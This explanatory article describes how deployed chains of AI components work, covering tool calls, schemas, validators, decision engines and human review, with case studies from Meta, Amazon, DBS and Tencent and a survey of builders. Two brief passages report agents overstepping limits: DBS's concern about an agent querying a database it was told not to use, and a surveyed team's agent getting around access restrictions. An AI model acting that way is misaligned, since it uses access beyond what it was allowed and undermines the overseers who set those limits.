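# Chains of AI Components in Deployed Systems

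## How a chain of AI components works

A chain of AI components is a software system in which the output of one component becomes the input of the next and at least one component is a language model. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and continues it with plausible text. The other components may be more models, tools such as a search engine or a payment service, programs that check outputs, or ordinary code. Examples include a customer-service system that reads an email, looks up the order and issues a refund, and a program that summarises job applications and feeds the summaries to a scoring rule. Some writers call these chains compound AI systems, after a 2024 essay by researchers at Berkeley.

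A hand-off occurs when one component passes its output to the next. In many chains, no person reads these outputs, so an error in one continues through the chain until another component stops it or the system acts on it.

### From a chat window to a chain

In a chat window, a person types a question, the model answers, and the person judges the answer. If it looks wrong, the person can ask again, look elsewhere or ignore it. If it is advice, the person also has to carry it out. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Rafael Granados describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user then opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. Granados considers this a drawback because the user spends time coordinating and verifying. It is also a safeguard, because every action goes through someone who can look at the actual calendar.

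Replacing that person with software removes the safeguard. A program needs the answer in a form it can parse, and it acts on whatever value appears in the expected place. A person can use a reply like "Yes, although the photo is a bit unclear", but a program that expects true or false can't easily handle it. The builder has to decide in advance how the program will treat the doubt, and the easiest option is to discard it.

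Early research on chaining kept a person involved. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) used the task of rewriting blunt feedback on a presentation to make it friendlier and add concrete suggestions. A single prompt produced a rather impersonal paragraph that missed several of the problems. The chain used the same model three times, first to split the feedback into separate problems, then to propose fixes for each, and finally to write the paragraph. Twenty people tried tasks both ways and got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. However, they could read and edit everything that passed between the steps, so the gain may not carry over to a chain that runs unattended.

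### The tool call, step by step

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If a model writes that it has refunded a customer, that text alone doesn't move any money. To act, the model needs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for software to run a function such as a search, a database query or a payment.

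The weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling* shows the sequence.

1. The application sends the model a user's question ("What is the weather in Paris?") along with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, here get_weather, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and the parameters it takes, here a location.
2. Instead of an answer, the model returns the function name and the arguments: get_weather, location Paris.
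3. Ordinary code in the application reads the request and runs the function.
4. The code adds the result, 25 degrees, to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model: tool descriptions, question, request and result.
5. The model writes its answer, or requests another tool, in which case the application goes back to step 3.

The model receives a tool's description as text in its input but never the code behind the tool, so a vague description leads to bad calls. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly from the same description. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already has. For example, if the application knows the order number, it should pass that number directly to the refund function instead of giving the model a field to fill in, which removes one value the model could get wrong.

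Anthropic's interface attaches a stop reason to every reply, and the application keeps running tools in a loop as long as that reason is a tool request. Other stop reasons include a finished answer, a refusal and a length limit, and the application has to tell these apart. When Anthropic runs the tools on its own servers, as it does for web search, it caps the number of rounds. A model that reaches the cap returns a paused reply with the work incomplete. If the chain's code treats a paused or truncated reply as a finished answer, it passes incomplete work to the next component.

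Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the loop into symbols. Let h be the history so far, which begins with the task. At each step t:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The model's policy π picks an action a, usually a tool call, and the environment E returns an observation o. The function f appends both to the history, which the policy uses to pick the next action. The equations include no check that the observation is true or relevant. If a search returns the wrong customer's order, that order is added to the history, and every later step depends on a history that contains it.

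In *ReAct*, an early version of the loop, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a Google model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up the next sentence containing some phrase, and finish with an answer. The model wrote a short passage of reasoning before each action. The team limited it to seven steps for questions that draw on several articles and five for checking single claims, having found that more steps did not help. If the model ran out of steps, the system took a majority vote among answers the model had reasoned out without Wikipedia. In 23% of a hand-labelled sample of wrong answers, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had struggled to recover. In another common failure, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Today's models do far better, but they run in the same loop and still need a step limit.

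The methods behind these chains were developed over about three years. Wu and colleagues posted their paper on prompt chaining in October 2021 and presented it at a conference in 2022, the year of ReAct. OpenAI brought the idea into a commercial product in June 2023. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models trained to recognise when a request needed a function and to return the function's arguments in a set format. In *OpenAI*, a same-day blog note, Simon Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Developers still had to write a separate connection for every data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered an open standard, usually shortened to MCP, to replace these connections. By August 2026, ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP had reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic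 AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026).

### What a hand-off carries

A hand-off can be free text, a summary or structured fields. Free text keeps hedges and unusual details, but code cannot easily branch on it. A summary takes less compute to process, but a later component that receives only the summary has no access to what it omits. Structured fields, such as "category: billing" or "amount: 180", are the easiest for code to use but carry the least context.

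Developers used to struggle to get correctly formatted fields from a model. They would prompt it, parse the reply, find an error such as a missing bracket, and try again. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a fix in which the developer supplies a schema, a formal list of the permitted fields and their types. A model writes its output one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software determines which tokens would keep the output valid under the schema and sets the probability of all others to effectively zero. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the new model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the constraint added. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40%.

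Enforcing a schema guarantees the format of a model's output, but the values can be wrong. OpenAI warned at launch that the model "may still make mistakes within the values", and its current guide, *Structured outputs*, repeats the warning. For example, a schema can require a temperature to be a number between −130 and 130, but an incorrect reading of 25 on a freezing day would satisfy it.

OpenAI's system makes every field in the schema compulsory, so the model always writes something. The guide warns that the model may invent values to comply when the input has nothing to do with the schema. A developer can allow an empty value to mean "unknown", but has to think of adding it. In a plain true-or-false field, the model must write true or false even when the evidence is weak, and the next component cannot distinguish that value from a well-supported one.

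### Validators and what they receive

A validator is a component that accepts, rejects or scores another component's output. The errors it can catch depend heavily on what the builder lets it read, which varies considerably between the common types of validator.

A format check receives the output and the schema. It catches a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it has no access to the facts the output describes.

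A business rule receives field values and often a company record to compare them with. It can stop a refund larger than the price paid, or a claim on an order that never shipped. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 engineering post that many builders consult for design patterns, places such checks between the steps of a chain and calls them gates. In one example, a model writes an outline, and a check tests it against certain criteria before the model writes the document.

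A classifier sorts an input into categories, often with a score. It may be a small special-purpose model or a language model with a narrow prompt. Wu and colleagues used one to decide whether a question had an answer before the chain worked on it. Their example of a question without an answer was the square root of a banana. A classifier usually receives only the text it has to sort.

The most flexible validator is a second language model. The builder decides what goes in its prompt, which might include a policy or list of criteria, or the original evidence, along with the first model's output. Anthropic describes one arrangement in which one model answers users while another screens their requests for inappropriate content. It reports that this tends to work better than asking one model to do both. In another arrangement, one model writes a draft, a second criticises it, and the two steps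 repeat. Builders can also combine several checks by vote, choosing the number of votes required to balance the risk of blocking good outputs against the risk of letting bad ones through.

A wrong output that a validator passes is a false acceptance. The validator may have misjudged the evidence it had, or it may have lacked the evidence needed to catch the error. For example, a model that reads only a summary and a policy can check whether the summary fits the policy, but not whether the summary fits the photograph it describes. Giving the model the photograph helps only partly, because two models may misread the same photographs. Errors that two components tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and the more of these a validator shares with the model it checks, the less it adds as a check.

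### The decision engine

Many chains end with a decision engine, the component that turns fields, scores or a summary into an action. It is often a few lines of code. A rule might pay a claim if the damage field is true and the amount is under a limit. A threshold might approve a transaction if its fraud score is below 0.3. A statistical model might use twenty fields to calculate a probability of default, and a threshold then determines whether to approve or refuse the loan. Anthropic's post mentions refunds as an action that code can handle in a customer-support system.

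The decision engine acts on the values it receives, normally without information about their source. An order price from a database is almost certainly right, while a damage flag may rest on a model's reading of a blurred picture. Both arrive as fields, and a simple rule gives them equal weight. A builder can pass along a confidence score or the source of each value and write rules that use them, but the chain runs without this extra work.

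### Workflows and agents

Something has to determine which component runs next. That is the orchestrator, and it may be code or a model.

The builders of a workflow fix its steps in advance. Tang, Zhou and Chen describe one in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), built in n8n, a platform on which people connect apps and models by drawing a diagram. Every 15 minutes, the workflow fetches new messages from a Gmail account, and a small language model sorts them into categories such as high priority, inquiry and billing. Each category has its own prompt, which a model uses to draft a reply. Replies to urgent messages include clarifying questions, and replies about bills include amounts and due dates. The workflow then labels the message and saves the reply as a draft, so a person still has to send it. n8n stores the whole design in a file, which lets Tang and colleagues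 see whether a check follows a model or whether a failed step triggers a retry. They can't tell from the file whether a fallback branch ever runs, or works when it does.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next step, so nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take or in what order. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where the builder cannot specify the steps in advance, such as a software change that may touch two files or thirty. It also warns of higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors", and notes that builders commonly limit the number of rounds. For well-defined tasks it prefers workflows, which are more predictable, and it thinks a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications.

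The line between workflows and agents is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Anthropic found that some of its customers use "agent" for systems that follow a predefined workflow, and an n8n workflow can include an agent as one step. Asking who or what picks the next step at a particular point is usually more informative than asking which label fits the whole system.

When two or more agents exchange messages or results, the chain is a multi-agent system. A lead agent might divide up a research question, send the parts to several workers and combine what they return. A single agent keeps one running history, all of which is available at every step. In a multi-agent system, each agent keeps its own history and sends the others compressed messages, which Kim and colleagues describe as lossy communication. A multi-agent system therefore has the same hand-off problem as a chain that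 passes summaries.

### Where people come in

A builder can put a person before each action, on selected cases only, or after the fact.

A human gate is a point at which the chain stops until a person approves. OpenAI recommended gates in its 2023 announcement of function calling, advising developers to ask for the user's confirmation before the system sent an email, posted online or bought something. Of these arrangements, only the gate gives a person the chance to catch every error before it has consequences, but waiting for approval takes up much of the time that the chain saved.

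Escalation means sending only doubtful or high-stakes cases to a person. It is much cheaper than having a person review every case, but it relies on something in the chain to recognise which cases to send. High stakes are easy to recognise when they are an amount of money. Doubtful cases are harder to recognise because a model may write a wrong value with no sign of uncertainty, and the case then goes through without human review.

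With sampling, staff review a share of finished cases. If they read one case in fifty, they have a 2% chance of seeing any particular mistake, and by then the system has already sent the email or the money. Sampling is good for finding kinds of mistakes that keep happening.

An agent's autonomy does not follow from how capable its model is. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the choice among them as a design decision. A weak agent that runs unattended in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. Tang and colleagues found that approval gates, one way to provide for review, were relatively uncommon in public n8n files.

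A reviewer's position in the chain matters less if their screen doesn't show the information they need. A person who approves refunds from one-line summaries has the same limited information as a second model reading those summaries, and works more slowly.

### An invented example: the broken lamp

In this invented example, an online shop uses a chain to handle damage claims. The shop's policy is to refund items that arrive broken if the customer reports the damage within 14 days and supplies a photo. A rule automatically pays any claim under 200 euros, and larger claims go to staff.

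A customer writes that a 180-euro lamp arrived broken, and attaches a photo that shows a torn cardboard box but not the lamp.

The intake model, a language model with access to the order system, requests the order record. Code fetches it and returns the price and the delivery date. The model then fills in the claim form with "damaged: true" and the summary "Lamp arrived broken, reported next day, photo supplied." A format check confirms that the fields are present and of the right type. A second language model compares the summary with the refund policy and approves it. The payment rule then issues the refund.

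| Component | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Intake model | Customer's message, photo, order record | "damaged: true" and the one-line summary |
| Format check | The completed form | Pass |
| Checking model | The summary and the refund policy | Pass |
| Payment rule | "damaged: true", amount 180 euros | Refund of 180 euros |
| Support staff | Nothing, as the claim was under 200 euros | No review |

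The customer may well be honest and the lamp may well be broken, but the chain erred by recording the damage as established when the evidence left it open. The customer reported a broken lamp, and the photo showed a torn box. The intake model merged the two into a single "true", in a field that had no option for "cannot tell".

After that, each component did what its builder had asked. The form was complete, and the summary met every condition in the policy because it described a broken item, reported in time, with "photo supplied." That phrase was accurate, but a reader would take it to mean a photo of a broken lamp. The price was also correct, since it came from the order system. Only the intake model had the photo, so a third or fourth check on the summary would have passed it too.

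The check cannot succeed without the photo, so the shop could send the photo to the checking model. Every image would then be processed twice, and both models might still mistake a torn box for a broken lamp. The shop could also split the field in two, one for what the customer claims and one for what the photo shows, and allow "cannot tell" in the second. The payment rule could then trigger a request for another photo or pass the case to staff, though a larger number of honest customers would wait longer for their money.

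Or the shop might reasonably decide to pay unproven claims under 200 euros, because disputing them costs more. It would then want to know how many such claims it pays, but it couldn't count them from its records, because every claim is recorded as "damaged: true".

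## Builders' accounts of chains in use

The lamp shop is fictional, but companies have described many real chains in technical papers, engineering posts and interviews. Builders have the code and the logs, so they can say exactly what one component passes to the next, which an outsider rarely can. But they also decide what to publish, and most have a reason to make the system look good.

### Meta's system for hijacked advertising accounts

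*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain at Meta that looks for hijacked advertising accounts. An attacker who takes over an established business's account inherits its good record, which helps fraudulent ads get past the initial checks.

Two other kinds of account can look much like a hijacked one. In an abusive account, the rightful owner runs ads that break the rules. An honest business may also suddenly change its ads, language or target countries when it enters a new market. Meta helps the owner of a hijacked account to recover it but penalises the owner of an abusive one, so if it mistakes a hijacked account for an abusive one, it can penalise the victim of a theft.

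The chain starts with an agent that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its prompt contains a checklist that Meta drew up with its own experts, which includes whether the website behind an ad is newly registered and whether the person who created the ad fits the account's history. The agent has 31 tools for finding the answers and can take at most 25 steps. Over 330 reviews, it made a median of one tool call and a mean of 3.6, and an average review took about 175 seconds. Palma and colleagues attribute this time to tools running one after another, which is a little puzzling if half of the reviews made no more than one call.

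The agent returns a record in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The record contains the agent's verdict, its confidence, a written explanation and a dozen true-or-false fields. It also contains a rating of "suspicious", "normal" or "inconclusive" for each of ten components of the case, such as the payment history or the destination website. The lamp shop's form had no equivalent of "inconclusive". Code then adds some numbers directly from the tools, such as the age of the account's connections, and passes everything except the written explanation to the decision engine.

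This hand-off still has weak points. If the agent leaves a field out, the code fills in a default, and the engine will treat it as a finding unless something marks it as a default. Meta's logs keep the fields but not the raw tool results, so nobody can check later whether good evidence supported a "suspicious" judgement. Palma and colleagues' claim that the same account produces the same fields on every run also seems too strong, because the judgements come from a model at its normal randomness setting and the team has not run it several times on the same frozen evidence.

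### From evidence to verdict

Meta's decision engine has three layers: learned rules, a probability estimate and a procedure for contradictory evidence.

The rule layer learns from accounts that experts have already labelled. It picks one hijacked account, lists the facts that hold for it, and assembles a rule from that list. It then sets aside every hijacked account that the rule matches and starts again with one of the rest. To choose among possible conditions, it calculates a gain:

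Gain = t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of hijacked and other accounts that the rule matches without the new condition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers it matches with the condition, and t is the number of hijacked accounts it matches both with and without it. Suppose a rule matches 20 hijacked accounts and 20 others, and a new condition would narrow this to 15 and 5. The share of hijacked accounts rises from 50% to 75%, and the gain is about 8.8. A condition that left 2 hijacked accounts and no others would raise the share to 100%, but its gain would be only 2, so the formula favours rules that cover many cases. The layer also learns rules that recognise legitimate accounts.

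The probability layer uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. It estimates how often each feature occurs among hijacked accounts and among the others, and multiplies the estimates together as if the features were independent. Each estimate is (N + 1) / (M + 2), where M is the number of labelled accounts in the class and N is the number of those with the feature. The added 1 and 2 matter when examples are scarce. If a feature never occurred in 50 hijacked accounts, an uncorrected estimate of zero would rule out hijacking for any account with that feature, regardless of other evidence. The corrected estimate is 1/52, or about 2%. However, the features are far from independent, because they include the agent's findings, the rules built from those findings, and combinations of rules. The same fact can therefore count several times.

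The engine classifies an account as hijacked if a rule matches or the probability passes a threshold, provided that the probability also clears a minimum. The contradiction layer then handles conflicting evidence, such as a sudden change of behaviour on a verified agency's account. It can overturn a positive result that has a low probability, or a negative one that only just fell short.

When Palma and colleagues switched the vetoes and rescues on and off in tests, every performance measure stayed exactly the same. Feeding the contradictions into the naive Bayes layer as extra features seemed to help a little, as did the minimum probability, but neither gain was statistically significant. The team has kept the vetoes and rescues in the hope that they will become useful with more labelled cases. The three layers together take about 21 milliseconds.

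### Changing only the decider

The most useful result in the Meta paper comes from holding the agent's evidence fixed and changing only what turns it into a verdict. The test accounts were hard cases from production, which experts had labelled. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really were hijacked, and recall is the share of hijacked accounts that the system flagged. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four possible outcomes:

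MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are correct positive and negative verdicts, while FP and FN are incorrect ones. The result is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Plain accuracy would be misleading because only about 15% of the accounts were hijacked, so a system that never flagged anything would be right about 85% of the time.

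| Decider | Wrongly flagged | Hijackings missed | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 138 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.920 | 0.295 |
| Learned rules alone | 46 | 16 | 0.425 | 0.680 | 0.425 |
| Full decision engine | 41 | 17 | 0.446 | 0.660 | 0.435 |
| Random forest | 33 | 23 | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.386 |
| Human reviewers | 25 | 24 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.422 |

The agent's prompt includes an instruction to assume that an account is not hijacked unless the evidence is clear and strong. The agent still flagged 184 accounts, only 46 of them correctly. The decision engine removed 97 of the 138 false positives, but also 13 of the 46 true positives. The rise in MCC is statistically significant (p = 0.018), although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.026 to 0.245, so the true gain could be small.

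By these counts, this trade-off is worthwhile if missing one hijacking does less harm than wrongly flagging about seven accounts. Palma and colleagues criticise another method for missing hijackings in exchange for higher precision, because each missed hijacking leaves an attacker active on a real business's account. The same objection applies to their own engine, though less strongly.

The paper also describes its sample inconsistently, giving the total as 397 accounts but the number hijacked as 60 in one place and 50 in another. The counts in the table match 50 hijacked accounts, and the correlations can be reproduced only with a total of about 314 accounts, presumably those that human reviewers had also judged. In an appendix covering all 397 accounts, 60 of them hijacked, precision rises from 0.248 to 0.400, recall falls from 0.917 to 0.600, and MCC rises from 0.304 to 0.376, about half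 the headline gain. The team tested significance only on the smaller sample.

The engine also had an advantage that had little to do with its design. It had learned from expert labels, and its thresholds were tuned on them, while the agent had only its prompt. A better prompt or a majority vote over several runs might have closed part of the gap. Palma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this, partly because they lack the raw tool results for a fair comparison. It is also unclear whether the engine needs all its parts. The rules alone did almost as well, and the engine's lead over a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, could be due to chance. On a different set of 975 accounts, about 70% of them hijacked, the random forest did slightly better.

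Most of the remaining false positives (109 of the agent's 138 and 32 of the engine's 41) involve businesses that changed their ads, language or target countries. The engine can give less weight to a field that reports such a change, but it can't look at the ads again to see whether the change makes sense.

The human reviewers in the comparison were trained contractors, who scored an MCC of 0.422 against the engine's 0.435. The difference is not significant, and the interval around it is wide enough that either could be clearly better. In use, the engine decides automatically, and people review only a subset of what Meta calls managed accounts, where a wrong verdict would do the most damage to a business.

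### Invoices in stages

Invoice processing is more orderly, and builders often divide it into fixed stages. The system in *MADP* (2026) classifies each document, parses it and extracts the data. It sends documents it can't classify or parse for manual inspection, and staff can correct doubtful cases on a validation screen. Most invoices need no human intervention. The system is in production, and by January 2026 it had received 955 documents and handled 926 of them (97%) without falling back on another process.

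The 97% counts every invoice handled, even one that goes through with the wrong total, so it isn't comparable with the 85–95% accuracy rates for older text-recognition systems that the paper sets beside it. The paper also leaves the other 29 documents out of its accuracy evaluation. These had gone elsewhere because of unfamiliar formats, badly degraded images or a decision by the operator, so the evaluation probably covers easier documents than the company receives.

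Google Cloud has published a similar design in more detail in *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). The design has nine stages, each of which writes a numbered JSON file. A classifier identifies the document, an extractor pulls out the data, and four rounds of validation check details such as tax numbers and calculations. If one round rejects the invoice, the chain skips the remaining rounds and writes up the rejection. The last stages sort the line items into standard categories, write the decision and log it.

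A separate agent then checks the decision against a written rule book. When it finds a possible violation, it repeats the check twice and reports the problem only if all three runs agree. It treats ambiguous cases as compliant. Both choices reduce false alarms but increase false acceptances. If the model detects a certain violation two times out of three, and the runs are independent, all three will detect it only about 30% of the time. Experts can add rules to correct recurring mistakes, and software tests each proposed rule on past cases before an expert approves it. The code is public and works as a demonstration, but Omran and colleagues give no figures from a company that uses it.

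### A decision tree made of tools

Amazon's warehouse system takes more of the work away from the model. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that handles alarms on loading docks, where a local fault can spread within minutes. The chain follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether an error rate is above its threshold, and 19 possible actions, from sending an alert to shutting down equipment.

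In the original design, a main agent worked through the procedure and sent each question to a second agent. The second agent wrote new code each time to query the warehouse's data and replied in free text. A complicated alarm could take more than 100 model turns, mostly to work out the same queries as before.

The team had a model write one tool for each decision point in advance. Software tested every tool on labelled cases, and the model had up to three attempts to repair any that failed. A finished tool returns "true", "false" or "no data", with the measured value, the threshold and a short explanation. On separate test cases, 42 of the 44 tools were right every time. The team deployed the other two as well, because tools that failed typically missed only one to three of about 200 cases. If a tool crashes, the second agent goes back to writing code for that step.

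On 1,500 past alarms, the tools reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. They also cut the typical response time in production by 42%. In cases where the two designs disagreed, Kujanpää and colleagues found that the code-writing agent sometimes used a similar but wrong measurement, and sometimes reached the correct answer but reported it wrongly to the main agent. A fixed true-or-false result removes the reporting error.

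Fixed tools are less adaptable than freshly written code. One data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool comparing that number with a threshold of, say, 50 would have returned "false" from then on, in a valid format. A monitoring agent that reads the tools' logs in batches detected the change. Kujanpää and colleagues count this as a benefit of fixed tools, because their consistent outputs make such changes visible, whereas freshly written code may silently adapt. This benefit depends on something reading the logs.

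The system is in full use, and its tools have run on more than 5,000 alarms. The main agent follows the procedure to choose an action, and the procedure requires extra checks before the most expensive ones. For example, the agent can shut down a robot with a faulty suction cup only if the tools show that the remaining robots can handle the work or that keeping the faulty one running would be worse. People review new versions of the system rather than individual alarms. A new version first runs alongside the current one on live alarms, without affecting anything, and staff examine the cases where the two versions' results differ.

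### A router with a schema check

At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, staff can manage the training of recommendation systems by chat. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a router model that reads each message and assigns it to one of six categories, such as training a new model, retrying a failed job or "unknown". The router writes a short JSON record with the category, the business line, the date and any changes to the settings. Code checks this record against a schema before anything runs. The check should stop a request with a missing date or an impossible setting, but it would pass a request that names a valid business line other than the one the user meant.

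If a training job fails, another model reads the logs and proposes a fix. It receives at most 4 kilobytes from each of two logs, so it may not see the line that explains the failure. The chain then stops until a person approves the fix, rejects it or supplies a different one. If the model rates its confidence below 0.4, the system disables the approve option and the person has to write the new settings.

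Ao and colleagues considered involving people only when the model's confidence was low, but rejected the idea. Every fix changes shared infrastructure, and the company wants a record of who approved it in case it causes trouble later. A confidence threshold would not provide that record, even if the model's confidence estimates were accurate.

The wider platform had been running for 78 days, but this part was only a pilot, with two test accounts and 16 requests over eight days. Nine of the requests ran to completion. The schema check rejected none of the 16, so the pilot doesn't show how well the check would catch a bad request.

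### Credit memos at DBS

DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses a much longer chain that stops before the lending decision. In Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, describes 70 to 80 agents that prepare credit memos, the documents on which the bank bases its lending to large companies. The agents gather material from annual reports, financial statements, news and internal notes, and turn it into a draft with a fixed structure.

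The exact number of agents is uncertain. The bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told The Business Times of as many as 70. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, specialised agents perform more than 70 tasks, which does not necessarily mean one agent per task.

DBS limits the number of steps in a chain and applies checks between the stages, though Panchmatia does not explain what these checks test. One of Panchmatia's worries is that an agent will take the easiest route, for example by querying a second database to get a faster answer when told to use only one. Panchmatia says this has happened elsewhere but not at DBS. The bank's policy is to flag any such deviation and halt the process for review.

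The relationship manager, who looks after the client, then questions the draft through a chat window and asks for supporting evidence, and a credit manager makes the final decision. People have a much stronger role here than at Meta, but the system that wrote the draft also answers the questions about it. If it overlooked a lawsuit in a footnote of an annual report, the relationship manager may have to open the report to find out.

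After a pilot with 150 employees, DBS began a rollout to about 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers in 2026. Credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and the bank's target, according to finews.asia, is to cut this work by at least 30%. None of the three accounts gives an error rate for the drafts.

### What builders leave out

Published accounts are a poor guide to how often chains succeed, since companies have little reason to describe the ones they abandoned. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at examples from banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. At one of these companies, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, 88% of trial AI projects never came into wide use. If that is at all typical, the systems companies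 write about are a small, successful minority.

When companies admit to failures, they tend to be vague. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four large companies. The Salesforce executive conceded, "We chased too much all at once", but the article does not describe a specific project that went wrong. Neither that executive nor the chief information officer of Kyndryl, a technology services company, knew how many of their company's workflows used agents. If their companies don't have that count, they are unlikely to know their chains' error rates. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan reported large savings after agents had processed about $500 million in invoices over six months, but did not say how many invoices contained mistakes.

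Even careful builders have to choose how to measure their own work, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Digibee, which sells software for connecting business systems, compared two AI systems that build these connections. In the new system, described in *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026), a strong model plans the steps, smaller models fill in the details, and a validator and a test run check the result. In October, the new system's pass rate was 17.6 percentage points higher, based on each system's own reports. The gap was 11.9 points after the team applied the same standard to both systems and discounted validator errors that the team itself had judged to be false alarms. With those errors counted, the gap was 4.3 points, which could easily be chance.

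In November, Chaves and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer versions of both systems and added 32 cases that had not been used to develop either. The new system was still cheaper and faster, but its pass rate was no longer higher. They deserve credit for publishing this, because readers who saw only the October results would have found a clear gain in reliability and no reason to doubt it.

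Trade secrets add to the difficulty. Meta treats the part of its prompt that describes the signs of fraud as proprietary and withholds it, and Amazon gives its response times only as percentages of the old system's. Ao and colleagues report that their platform cut the time needed to set up a new business line from about 14 days to 3, but they say this estimate comes from their own recollection.

The detailed accounts also come mostly from large companies with research staff. A small shop that connects its inbox to a refund system has no reason to write a paper about it, and probably doesn't have the labelled cases it would need to count the system's mistakes.

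## Surveys and interviews with builders

In surveys and interviews, researchers ask the same questions of many builders, including people who would never write a paper. This gives a better idea of how common a design is than single accounts do, but with less detail. The researchers rarely see code or logs, and mostly have to rely on what the builders say their systems do.

The most comprehensive study of this kind is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Berkeley and four other institutions. The group interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 responses to an online questionnaire between April and November 2025. They use "agent" loosely, for systems in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps, so many of the systems they count are workflows.

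### From 306 responses to 22

Only 111 of the 306 people said what stage their system had reached. Pan and colleagues base their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional and people could decline the whole second half of the questionnaire, so many of the figures rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Deployed systems | Answers | Share | 95% interval |
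|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly serve people, not other software | 67 | 92.5% | 84–97% |
| Aim to raise productivity | 66 | 80% | 69–88% |
| Run at most ten steps before needing user input | 60 | 68% | 56–79% |
| Use some form of human checking | 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
| Use some form of checking by a model | 31 | 52% | 35–68% |
| Use rule-based checks | 31 | 42% | 26–59% |
| Combine several models on one task | 22 | 59% | 39–77% |

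The intervals assume random sampling, but this sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The last row comes from 13 people out of 22, so the true share could be anything from a minority to a large majority.

Readers easily overlook these numbers. For example, *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), a blog post that drew on the study, described it as a survey of over 300 teams with agents in production.

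### Short chains with fixed steps

Most of the systems exist to save time. Among the builders surveyed, 80% wanted higher productivity, 72% wanted to cut hours of human work, and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Of 31 respondents, only 39% had compared their system with ordinary software or with people doing the job.

How quickly a system finishes a single case matters less. Two-thirds of 53 respondents would accept a wait of minutes or longer, and interviewees said that even a five-minute wait is more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. Accepting longer waits also leaves time for a person to look at the result.

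Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use fixed workflows. One team automates insurance approvals for medical treatment. Its system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A model determines how to carry out each step but can't skip or reorder them. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints. That agent migrates code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, where automated tests check each change before the team merges it.

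Interviewees said they limit what their systems can do because they cannot yet rely on them. Six teams let the system read data but not change anything. At one of these, an agent investigates outages and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but reports that the agent can get around these restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

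Half of the interviewed teams combine several models. Some send simple subtasks to a cheaper model, and voice services pair a language model with one that produces speech. One team kept an old model running alongside a newer one because the newer one broke its workflow. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that such problems are common. In an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. Replacing a model with a better one can make the chain worse, because prompts and checks tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

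### How much a person sees

Builders of deployed systems mostly report short runs, human users and human checks, which is evidence against the idea that these chains run without people. In the full set of responses, undeployed systems tend to run for more steps and rely less on human checking. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams restrict autonomy when they move to production. That may be right, but a survey taken at one time can't rule out that the more autonomous systems were newer and their builders had not deployed them yet.

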